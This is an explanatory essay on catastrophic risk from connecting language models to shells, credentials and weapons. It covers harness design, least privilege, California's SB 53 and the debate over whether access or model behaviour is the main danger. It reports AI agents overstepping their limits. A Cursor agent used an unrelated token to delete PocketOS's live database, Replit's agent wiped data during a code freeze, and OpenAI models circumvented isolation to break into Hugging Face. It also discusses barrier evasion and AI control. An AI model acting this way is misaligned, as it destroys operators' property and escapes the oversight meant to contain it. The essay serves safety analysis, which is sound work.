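# Catastrophic risk from connecting language models to weapons and computer systems, whatever the models intend

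## How a language model comes to act on the world

A language model is a computer program that developers train on an enormous body of writing to continue whatever text it is given. Its output might be an answer, a translation or a few lines of code. That output can damage something only if a person acts on it or software carries it out.

Companies now build and sell a great deal of software that lets language models edit files, run programs and change systems that customers depend on. The same fairly simple method could connect a model to a weapon. The catastrophic risk is that one of these connections leads to mass death or a very large economic loss. People who worry about this risk disagree about its source. Some hold that the danger comes from whoever makes the connection, because an unconnected model can only write. Others answer that once a model can act, its behaviour determines what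 happens, even if the model wants nothing.

### From text to a command

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model on its own as having "textual impact only", while an agent manipulates its environment directly. The software that lets the model act is the harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the scaffolding around a model, including its loop, tools and guardrails.

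Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, runs on the user's own computer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes its harness in enough detail to follow one request from start to finish. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the software.

Before sending that sentence to the model, the harness puts it in a longer text, the prompt. The prompt holds general instructions, a list of the available tools, a message about permissions and a note of the folder the user is working in, followed by the user's request. One of the listed tools is a shell, a program for operating a computer by typing commands. A shell command can print a file, but it can also delete a folder, install a program or contact another machine. An agent with shell access can run such commands with whatever rights the account has.

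The model then continues the text with either a message for the user or a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. In Bolin's example, the request names the shell tool and gives the command `cat README.md`, which would print the contents of the file. At this point the request is only text, and the command runs only if the harness executes it.

The harness runs the command to print the README, which turns the model's text into action. It would run a command to erase the project in the same way. The harness then adds the command's output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model can now use the file's contents to request an edit, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message reporting that the diagram is in place. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it produces that message, so a user who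 typed one sentence may have set off hundreds of commands, most of which nobody read beforehand.

### What the command can reach

A system may have barriers, meaning anything that can stop a harmful action after the model has chosen it. Codex has a sandbox that limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. It also has an approval rule, which makes the harness ask the user before running certain commands.

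The permissions message in the prompt describes these limits to the model, but the message is just text, and it helps only as far as the model follows it. The sandbox is supposed to enforce the limits whatever the model writes. However, Bolin explains that the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that the user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

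Once a command is past the barriers, its reach depends on the account that runs it and on the credentials within that account's grasp. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. Programmers often store credentials on a machine so that their programs can log in to other services without anyone typing a password, and a command from an agent can usually pick them up just as a command from the programmer can. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this inherited power ambient authority, and describes an agent as four things together:

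A = (M, T, E, P)

M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the authority and privileges available to the agent. In Goel's account, risk arises when P exceeds what the task requires and the agent can use the excess through its tools. Least privilege, a long-standing security rule, limits this excess by giving a program only the rights its task needs.

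Two agents with the same M can therefore pose very different risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that moves from a personal phone to a corporate laptop inside a company network, where it can access different data and the stakes are different. A list of an agent's own permissions also doesn't always show everything it can do. Goel describes an agent that runs in a sealed container but has permission to start a company's automated release process. That process uses its own credentials, often including those for the live product, so the agent can cause changes it isn't permitted to make directly.

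Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. On a task that required only reading and writing files, the agent used the shell in four of ten runs. It never did so after Goel restricted the list of tools, but that result was almost guaranteed, since a model cannot use a tool that the harness no longer offers. The four runs are more informative because the model chose a broader power than the task required. In a second task, secrets stored in the agent's environment leaked in all ten runs, and in none after Goel removed them. The experiment used one model and ten runs per condition, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is, and Goel presents it that way.

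Least privilege is hard to follow in practice. A coding agent, for example, needs a shell to run tests, but it can use that shell to do many other things. Human approval of each risky step gives the most security of the measures Goel compares, but it is slow, and people who have to approve too many requests stop examining them. Any access the agent has beyond what it needs can be misused through its own mistakes or through prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads.

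### A harmful act that nobody wanted

In December 2025 a service at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times's account, in which the agent deleted the system to rebuild it and the outage lasted 13 hours. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review its changes. Amazon later introduced safeguards, including review by a second person.

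Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. The Decoder reports that a spokesperson called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents about outages that at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". That wording was removed before staff met to discuss the incidents.

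The two accounts disagree about the cause, but neither suggests that anyone meant to take the service down. The engineers wanted a working system. Deleting something and rebuilding it is a normal repair on a test machine, and an agent can request it without any goal of causing an outage. A model's behaviour is what it does in a given situation, and investigators can often read it from a log that shows which commands ran, in what order and under whose permissions. Intent is a goal of causing the harm. People can have such a goal, but whether models can is disputed, and the log of the Amazon outage would look the same either way.

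Amazon's explanation is compatible with this description of the agent's behaviour. An overly broad permission made the deletion possible, but somebody or something still had to issue the command. As the company says, an engineer could have issued the same command by hand, but one outage is not enough to determine how often an engineer would have chosen to.

### Three links to a weapon

A model can be connected to a weapon through people instead of software. If it gives information to people who are trying to build or use a weapon, they read the text and carry it out, as a harness does for a coding agent. They still need materials, equipment, skill and time, and they may fail or get caught. Least privilege offers little protection here, because the model needs no tool or credential beyond an ordinary chat window. The risk depends on whether the model answers, whether a filter catches the answer,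 and how much the answer adds to what the people could have found elsewhere.

A model that recommends military targets takes in reports, images or intercepted messages and produces a name, a location or a ranked list. A person then decides whether to attack. How well that person serves as a barrier against bad recommendations depends on how much time they have and whether any of the information they check comes from a source other than the model.

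A model controls a weapon when its output goes to software that steers or fires the weapon. The weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. Governments are still arguing about regulating autonomous weapons.

A small change to a harness can turn a model that recommends actions into one that controls them. Bolin mentions that a Codex user can change the approval mode mid-session, after which the harness sends the model the new rule and continues. Military systems have many more parts than a coding tool. Still, a model whose target nominations go to a person for approval may produce exactly the same text as one whose nominations go straight to the weapon, so an observer who studied only the model could not tell which arrangement was in place.

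### Catastrophe as California defines it

A 13-hour outage in a billing tool is not a catastrophe, but judging how close such incidents come to one requires a threshold. California has set one in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. The law places duties on the developers of frontier models, meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put the law into practice, that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

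The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a certain size. The harm must be the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must arise from a single incident, so a thousand small losses do not add up to a catastrophe. Property includes intangible property, which matters for attacks on computer systems. And the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

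- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both the specified conduct and the specified scale of harm. A model that escapes its developer's control without harming anyone meets it only if such an escape poses a foreseeable risk of harm on that scale.

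Most of the statute's wording concerns what the model does, whatever its intent. Helping with a nerve agent counts whether or not the model has a purpose. The statute does not define "cyberattack" or require a motive for one. "Evading" may suggest a purpose in everyday speech, but the text does not require one. The list of crimes is harder to apply to a model because murder and theft depend partly on the offender's state of mind. A court that asked whether a model's conduct would be murder if a human had done it would have to decide what to imagine the human was thinking, a question the legislature did not resolve.

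The statute's definition covers the three links to a weapon unevenly. Supplying information counts only if it concerns one of the four listed classes of weapon and is not publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. The definition does not mention recommending targets for bombs or missiles, and its clause on unsupervised conduct would not apply if a person really reviewed each recommendation. That clause could cover a model that fired a conventional weapon without such a person, but the statute also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. An air strike could therefore kill far more than 50 people and still not be a catastrophe under the law. The definition's numbers are still a useful measure of scale where the law does not apply.

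Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. Two of the four kinds require death or injury, and a third requires that a catastrophic risk has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to draw out deception. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a broader law in August. Its proposal would cover models still in training or evaluation, and would have developers watch for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security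 controls" and expose that party's confidential information. That wording sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars and does not mention intent.

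## The argument that access is the danger, and the reply

People trying to prevent such a catastrophe must divide their effort between the model itself and limits on what it can reach. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued since 2024 that most of that effort belongs outside the model. Events in 2026 led them to change parts of the argument, but not its main conclusion.

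### What a model cannot see

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) discusses phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A typical one warns of an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a file. A colleague might send the same words, since only the file is malicious, and the model that writes the email never sees it. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so to be sure that a model never helped one, its developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests.

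Giving the model the missing context could backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute. To judge what a user intends, a model would need a great deal of information about that user. Giving it that information would widen its access, which violates the principle of least privilege, and would create something new for attackers to steal.

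Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences at the places where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, and screening orders for biological materials works in a similar way. Their 2024 essay is mostly about misuse, but they think the argument also applies in many cases of accidents and prompt injection, "though less strongly".

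The 2025 essay extends the argument to accidents and to models that act against the wishes of their developers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment. They accept that capability will keep increasing but want to keep it from becoming power, using methods from older branches of engineering: least privilege, audits, monitoring, fail-safes that leave a broken system in a safe state, circuit breakers that stop a system at a threshold, and designs that let people undo what it did. They put much less weight on alignment, the attempt to make a model act as its developers and users intend.

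Safety engineers have long assessed systems for the setting in which they will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for the road layouts, speed limits and weather in which it will operate. Work on frontier models more often examines properties that aren't tied to a particular setting, such as whether a model can evade human control.

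Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to withhold power from a system that would misuse it, because organisations try out a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible would never be given an important job. They also think that carelessness costs money. They observe that among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety outcomes, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

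*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, is their most confident version of the argument. It says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", and that many limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, so that it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. The guide says that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

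The 2025 essay explicitly excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. The argument therefore covers a model with access to a command shell or a company network, or a terrorist using a chatbot. The essay does not claim that the same forces would keep a model away from missiles.

### A chatbot that only talks

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, made a blunter version of the case in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He listed six ways in which humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots, and found no plausible route from a language model to any of them. He called letting a chatbot decide on a nuclear launch "remarkably dumb and silly", and people who want to keep computers away from nuclear launch altogether agree. He argued that robots don't act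 by reading text, and that terrorists could learn from a chatbot only what they could find through a determined search of the literature. He added that if a chatbot could talk someone into releasing a weapon, a cult or a despot could too, so weapons controls should be robust to human folly in any case.

That last point still holds up well, but others are now out of date. Smith wrote that models could not interface with a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". Companies have since built and trained models to operate many kinds of systems. A harness can translate a model's text into commands for a robot, just as the Codex harness does for a shell. Smith also set the bar at human extinction, but a route that falls far short of that could still kill more than 50 people, which is enough to meet California's definition.

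Smith has since changed his mind. In February 2026 he published *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, which argues that humanity has little control over its destiny. When readers asked what had happened to his optimism, he replied with *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), subtitled "Things have gotten scarier since 2023", though he attributed some of his pessimism to a bad mood over a sick rabbit. By August he feared a specific scenario, described in *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026), in which a teenager in 2029 tells a model without safeguards to obtain viruses that could wipe out humanity. In *AI biosecurity*, published with Ramez Naam on 4 December 2026, he called the subject the most pressing issue facing humanity.

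The model in Smith's fictional scenario is "well-aligned" in the sense that it does only what the teenager says, so the intent is the teenager's. In 2023 Smith dismissed a chatbot's help to terrorists as a faster search engine, but he now fears a model that carries out the work itself. His change of mind fits the access argument better than a fear of models with their own goals, because a person still directs the model's use of the laboratory.

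### What a permission leaves open

A critic can agree that a model with no connections cannot delete anything and still object to each step of the access argument.

A permission limits a model to a class of acts, such as writing to a folder, running commands on a machine or changing the records in a table. An account that can correct one customer's address can often blank every address in the table, and the model chooses which to do. Engineers can narrow the class, but they can rarely narrow it until only good acts remain. An access-control system checks whether an account may write to the table, but usually not whether the new entry makes sense. It lacks the context to judge that, much as the model that writes the phishing email lacks context.

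In an accident, the model may have more context than the barrier. Unlike a criminal who hides the purpose of an email from the model, an engineer who wants a service repaired has no reason to hide anything. An agent that has read the files, error messages and instructions may have most of what it needs to tell a test machine from a live one. Whether that information changes what the agent does depends on the model. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) concludes that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are not useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay allows for exceptions, though its title reads like a blanket statement.

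Useful agents also need broad permissions. People buy an agent to handle jobs that nobody has spelled out in advance, and without a list of the steps, nobody can list the exact permissions it will need. A human could approve every action, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think this usually fails, because the reviewer starts approving everything without checking or customers choose a less safe product. They call the wish to have AI do larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation".

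They rely on staged adoption and the losses that failures cause to limit that temptation. Staged adoption catches common failures but often misses rare ones. Suppose a model makes a harmful choice once in every 100,000 consequential actions. A company that tests it on 10,000 such actions has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no harmful choice. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 actions without a harmful one, in conditions that resemble the real job. Few companies will wait that long if a rival has already moved ahead.

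Relying on the cost of failure to make companies careful has a similar weakness. A self-driving car company pays for a crash because people can see whose car crashed. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where harms have been very hard to trace to a product and market forces arguably did too little. They want regulation to fill such gaps. Some agent failures will be as obvious as a car crash, but a company that gives an agent careless permissions may save money for years before anything goes wrong, and its competitors will see those savings before they see any failure.

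Slow adoption also gives no protection against people who want to do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Their answer is resilience, which includes helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their own weaknesses. They doubt that restricting models would achieve much, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

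A capable model may also widen its own access. External limits are usually software, and software has flaws that a model may find. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models did so in July 2026, circumventing controls designed to isolate them from the internet. A model can therefore end up with much more access than people granted it. The incident happened during testing, which also counts against the claim that risks arise only at deployment.

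Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They argue that known methods would have prevented the July break-in. But they now describe control as an unsolved problem, whereas a year earlier they had written that it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect control to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

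They still think that further investment in control is more likely to be effective than further investment in alignment. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described alignment as "only one part" of a broad portfolio of defences. O'Keefe could probably accept that description, and the remaining disagreement is largely about how to divide investment between control and alignment.

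### The arithmetic of a harmful event

A simple formula makes that disagreement more exact:

expected harmful events = consequential actions × chance that an action is harmful × chance that barriers miss it

A consequential action is one that could do serious damage if it were the wrong one, such as a change to a live system. Suppose that agents take 10 million of these in a year, that 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and that barriers miss 1 harmful action in 100:

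10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1

If, for illustration, the agents choose 100 harmful actions a year and the barriers stop all but one on average, then one gets through in an average year. If these events are independent, about 37 percent of years will have none, and about 26 percent will have two or more.

Tighter permissions reduce the number of consequential actions, better training reduces the share that are harmful, and monitors and human checks reduce the share of harmful actions that get through. Halving any of these three factors halves the result, to an average of one event every two years. The calculation therefore gives no reason to single out either access or the model's behaviour as the cause.

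However, halving one factor may take much more effort or sacrifice than halving another. Halving the number of consequential actions could mean giving up half of the useful work, unless many of the actions were unnecessary. A company that uses someone else's model can add a monitor quickly but usually can't retrain the model. When Kapoor and Narayanan favour investment in control, they are making a claim about these differences, which the formula doesn't include.

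If agents take ten times as many consequential actions and nothing else changes, one event a year becomes ten. To keep it at one, developers would have to make harmful choices ten times rarer, the people who run the agents would have to make their barriers ten times less likely to miss one, or both groups would have to make smaller improvements that together cut the rate of events per action tenfold.

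The formula counts events of every size, so a billing outage and a poisoned water supply would each count as one. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes size into account by defining risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value of whatever is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. Benthall complains that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. A particular agent with a particular credential is much less vague. Access affects both how many consequential actions that agent takes and how much it can destroy with one of them, and Benthall's formula accounts for the second effect. The same mistaken deletion might waste an afternoon if it happens on a test machine and kill patients if it happens in a hospital.

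### When the factors depend on one another

The multiplication is correct only if the last factor is the chance that a harmful action gets past the barriers. Engineers may instead have measured how often barriers miss ordinary mistakes. If a model can defeat barriers, some harmful actions will be far harder to stop than those mistakes were.

Suppose that 10 of the 100 harmful actions in the example come with an attempt to get around the barriers, and that half of these attempts succeed. An agent that meets a refusal and tries another route would count as making such an attempt, whatever it wants. Barriers still miss 1 in 100 of the other 90 harmful actions. The expected number of events is now:

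90 × 1/100 + 10 × 1/2 = 5.9

Halving the miss rate for ordinary mistakes reduces the risk only from 5.9 to 5.45. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the ten attempts at evasion. To reduce that risk, developers have to train a model that makes fewer attempts or build barriers that can withstand them. A company that tested its barriers only on ordinary mistakes would not discover this problem.

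Copies of one model can also fail together. Thousands of companies may run the same model, and an input that leads one copy to a harmful action will probably lead many others to it. The average could stay at one failure a year even if a hundred happened on a single day and none in the rest of the century. California's threshold applies to a single incident, and a hundred simultaneous failures with one cause could plausibly count as one incident, while a hundred scattered failures would not. The barriers may also fail at the same time if the monitor runs on the same model as the agent and misses the same problems.

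Narayanan and Kapoor consider a case of this sort, in which one AI agent controls almost every consumer device and its misbehaviour might cause a catastrophic loss of data. They regard the concentration of power as the bigger problem and recommend decentralisation. That would help if the separate companies also used different models. If a thousand small firms all rented the same model, access would be spread among them, but the model could still misbehave in the same way at every firm.

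Attackers also make the calculation unreliable. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful action describes how a model behaves across the situations it ordinarily encounters, but an attacker looks for a situation that produces the action and then recreates that situation as often as possible.

### Two tests for an incident

Two comparisons can help separate the effects of access and behaviour. If a different model with the same task, tools and credentials does much less damage, the original model's behaviour made a difference. If the same model does much less damage with fewer tools or narrower credentials, the access made a difference.

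Goel's small experiment with leaking secrets tested the effect of access, because it changed only the model's environment and kept the model the same. Another test would keep the access the same and replace the model with a person. Amazon in effect predicted the result of that test when it said an engineer could have issued the command behind its outage.

Both tests can find an effect, and the size of each effect depends on the level of the other factor. Imagine two models, one careful and one careless. With narrow access, neither causes damage. With broad access, the careful model causes damage in 1 run out of 100 and the careless model in 20. Someone who compared the models only under narrow access would conclude that the choice of model made no difference, while someone who compared them only under broad access would find a twentyfold difference. Both experiments would be sound, but neither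 result would hold at the other level of access.

The comparison has to use settings that people might really choose. Any model is harmless if it has no access or refuses every request, so testing those extremes would automatically favour one side or the other. Each test also needs repeated runs, because the same model can act differently each time. A real incident is a single run with one model and one set of permissions. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct it and vary one thing at a time. Otherwise they have to compare it with similar incidents, which usually differ in several ways at once.

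A model that can widen its own access complicates both tests. Experimenters can fix the tools and credentials they hand over, but they can't assume the model will stay within them. They should hold the granted access fixed and record what the model actually reaches, because two models that reach different things with the same granted access have behaved differently.

### Causing harm and being to blame

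Suppose an owner leaves the gate open and the dog bites a passer-by. The owner deserves all the blame, and most people wouldn't hold the dog morally responsible. But a different dog might have stayed on the porch with the gate open, so the dog's temper was also part of the cause.

The same distinction between cause and blame applies to agents. A model's behaviour is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened, or would have been less likely, had the model behaved differently. Blame requires more, and normally falls on someone who had a duty, could have foreseen the harm and could have acted otherwise. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The word does invite readers to blame the software, but it would be equally mistaken to conclude from a company's negligence that the model's behaviour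 played no part.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish fairly well between responsibility for harm and its prevention. In 2024 they called responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and thought that developers should morally bear some of the costs to society, though they saw no legal tool to enforce this. In 2026 they argued that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and asked policymakers to make that clear. They added that recognising this responsibility would not by itself prevent further incidents.

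Several people can be to blame for one event, and their shares of the blame need not match the factors in the formula. The developer may have known that the model was prone to a certain mistake, an engineer may have granted a credential the task didn't need, and a manager may have removed a check to save time. The 2024 essay mentions the least cost avoider principle, under which liability falls on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If the credential was broader than the task needed, that is probably the organisation that granted it. If the model made a rare bad choice within a permission the task required, it may be the developer, since the customer cannot retrain the model.

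## A coding agent that deleted a company's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder published a long account of the deletion and the hosting company published a reply, so outsiders can learn much more about this case than about the Amazon outage.

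The agent came with Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X about 30 hours after the deletion.

### From a mismatched credential to an empty database

Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on the servers of Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

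The agent needed a credential to do that, and it found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway one request with the token, and Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database. As far as PocketOS could tell, its backups were deleted too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

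The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

PocketOS went without its data for roughly two days, although Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway blamed much of the delay on a support engineer who thought a colleague was already handling the request, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire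 Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Crane, however, says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply.

### What rests on the founder's word

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's programming interface ran the deletion with no way to undo it. The staging task, the mismatch, the unrelated file, the nine seconds and the scenes at the rental counters come only from Crane. Crane's post quotes the final command and the agent's later explanation, but not the log of the steps in between. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either.

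Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane says that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab lists kinds with narrower access that PocketOS could have used, but admits that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies offsite in case of disaster. The recovery supports Abdelwahab, but PocketOS could hardly have known in advance that its data was recoverable. Eleven days earlier, another customer had reported deleting the wrong volume, and a Railway employee said in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such a deletion was immediate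 and permanent.

### Which changes would have prevented the loss

People made several decisions that left the database exposed, and the agent made several choices that led to its deletion. The table covers these one at a time, with everything else held the same.

| Change | Who could have made it | Likely effect on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the token out of files the agent could read | PocketOS | Prevents the deletion, unless the agent finds another credential |
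| Narrow what the token can do | PocketOS and Railway | Prevents it only if the limit rules out deleting live storage |
| Ask for confirmation before deleting | Railway | Prevents it only if a person has to confirm |
| Delay every deletion by 48 hours | Railway | Lets PocketOS undo the deletion |
| Keep recent backups somewhere else | PocketOS or Railway | Allows the deletion but saves most of the data |
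| Report the mismatch and stop | The agent | Prevents it |
| Leave credentials from outside the task alone | The agent | Prevents it |
| Choose a repair that deletes nothing | The agent | Prevents it |
| Check what the volume holds | The agent | Prevents it if the agent then acts on the answer |

A better choice by the agent at almost any point would have saved the database. The human decisions varied more in their effect, and the token's effect is the hardest to judge. Abdelwahab describes tokens that customers can restrict to one workspace, project or environment. A token restricted to staging could not have deleted live storage. But PocketOS wanted this token for managing domains, presumably including those of its live service. A token restricted to the live environment might still have deleted the live database, because the restriction limits where a token works, not what it can do there.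 Crane wants customers to be able to restrict tokens by operation too, and a token restricted to managing domains would have stopped the agent.

An agent that can write a deletion command can usually also write "yes" when asked to confirm it. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to a person.

Railway chose the delay. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and after the incident Railway applied the same rule to deletion requests from programs. In August the user meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working, and Railway explained that the volumes were still in their 48-hour window. The delay also protects customers from human mistakes, and it would presumably have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April.

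Security companies mostly drew the same lesson. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, called the incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. That explains why the request succeeded, but does little to explain why the agent sent it. Anthropic had warned of this kind of behaviour more than two months earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model as "at times overly agentic", meaning that it took risky actions without first asking the user. A commentary on that document in The American Bazaar highlights tests in which the model found and used other people's access tokens.

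A customer can do little about such a tendency except work around it. In March another developer, Alexey Grigorev, lost the database of a course website when an agent running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted it. The hosting company restored it within 24 hours. Grigorev added more backups, daily tests of restoring them, and protection against deletion. Chandler notes that none of these precautions changed the agent. A less reckless model would also have protected customers whose hosts don't delay deletions.

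### What the "confession" can show

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", and said that it had guessed, had not checked, and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane called this a written confession, and many headlines followed.

The model wrote that answer as a continuation of a text that probably included the commands, their result and a question from an unhappy owner. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models draw on patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that they can be sycophantic. The answer may still describe the events correctly, but a different model given the same log and question might well have written a similar apology for something it never did. The "confession" is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted, whether it suggests an honest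 guess or something worse.

The rule that the agent quoted, and claimed to have broken, forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for keeping track of versions of code, and the request to Railway was not a git command, so the agent's claim goes further than the rule's wording. A sensible engineer would still have applied the rule to a database. Most news reports that repeated the claim left out the word "git". Crane says the project also had its own safety rules, but doesn't quote them.

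The same thing happened nine months earlier with Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by describing it to an agent. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out in July 2025 when the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent's explanation included "panicking" in response to empty queries, which is no better evidence of its state than the PocketOS apology. Replit's agent had an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval, so it disobeyed its instructions more clearly than the PocketOS agent did. But the freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's ability to change the database, which would have prevented the deletion even if the agent ignored the instruction.

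### Recognising a risk and acting on it

The PocketOS agent gave good reasons not to delete the volume, but only after deleting it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how often agents take risky actions even when they can identify the risks. The tests used ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model simulates the tools and makes up realistic results, so nothing real gets deleted.

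The researchers ran several agents on 144 tasks and collected 934 records of what they did. They kept the records that contained a risky action and removed near-duplicates, which left 328 cases. Each case became three tests. In the knowledge test, the model read a short description, such as an agent deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they were important, and said whether this was risky. In the identification test, it judged the full record of the same run. In the execution test, it took over the run just before the risky action and continued from there. A second model scored its next steps for safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

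The nine models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each passed more than 98 percent of the knowledge tests and scored between 60 and 88 percent on identification. Claude 3 Opus did best on execution, acting safely in 25.6 percent of cases, while the average was 13.3 percent. More capable models did not have a noticeably smaller gap between spotting a risk and avoiding it.

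The researchers built the tests from runs in which agents had already done something risky, so the execution scores describe hard cases. An agent that failed most of them could still behave safely in nearly all of its ordinary work. In the first two tests, the correct answer was always "yes, this is risky", so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 percent. The near-perfect knowledge scores may therefore partly reflect caution, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

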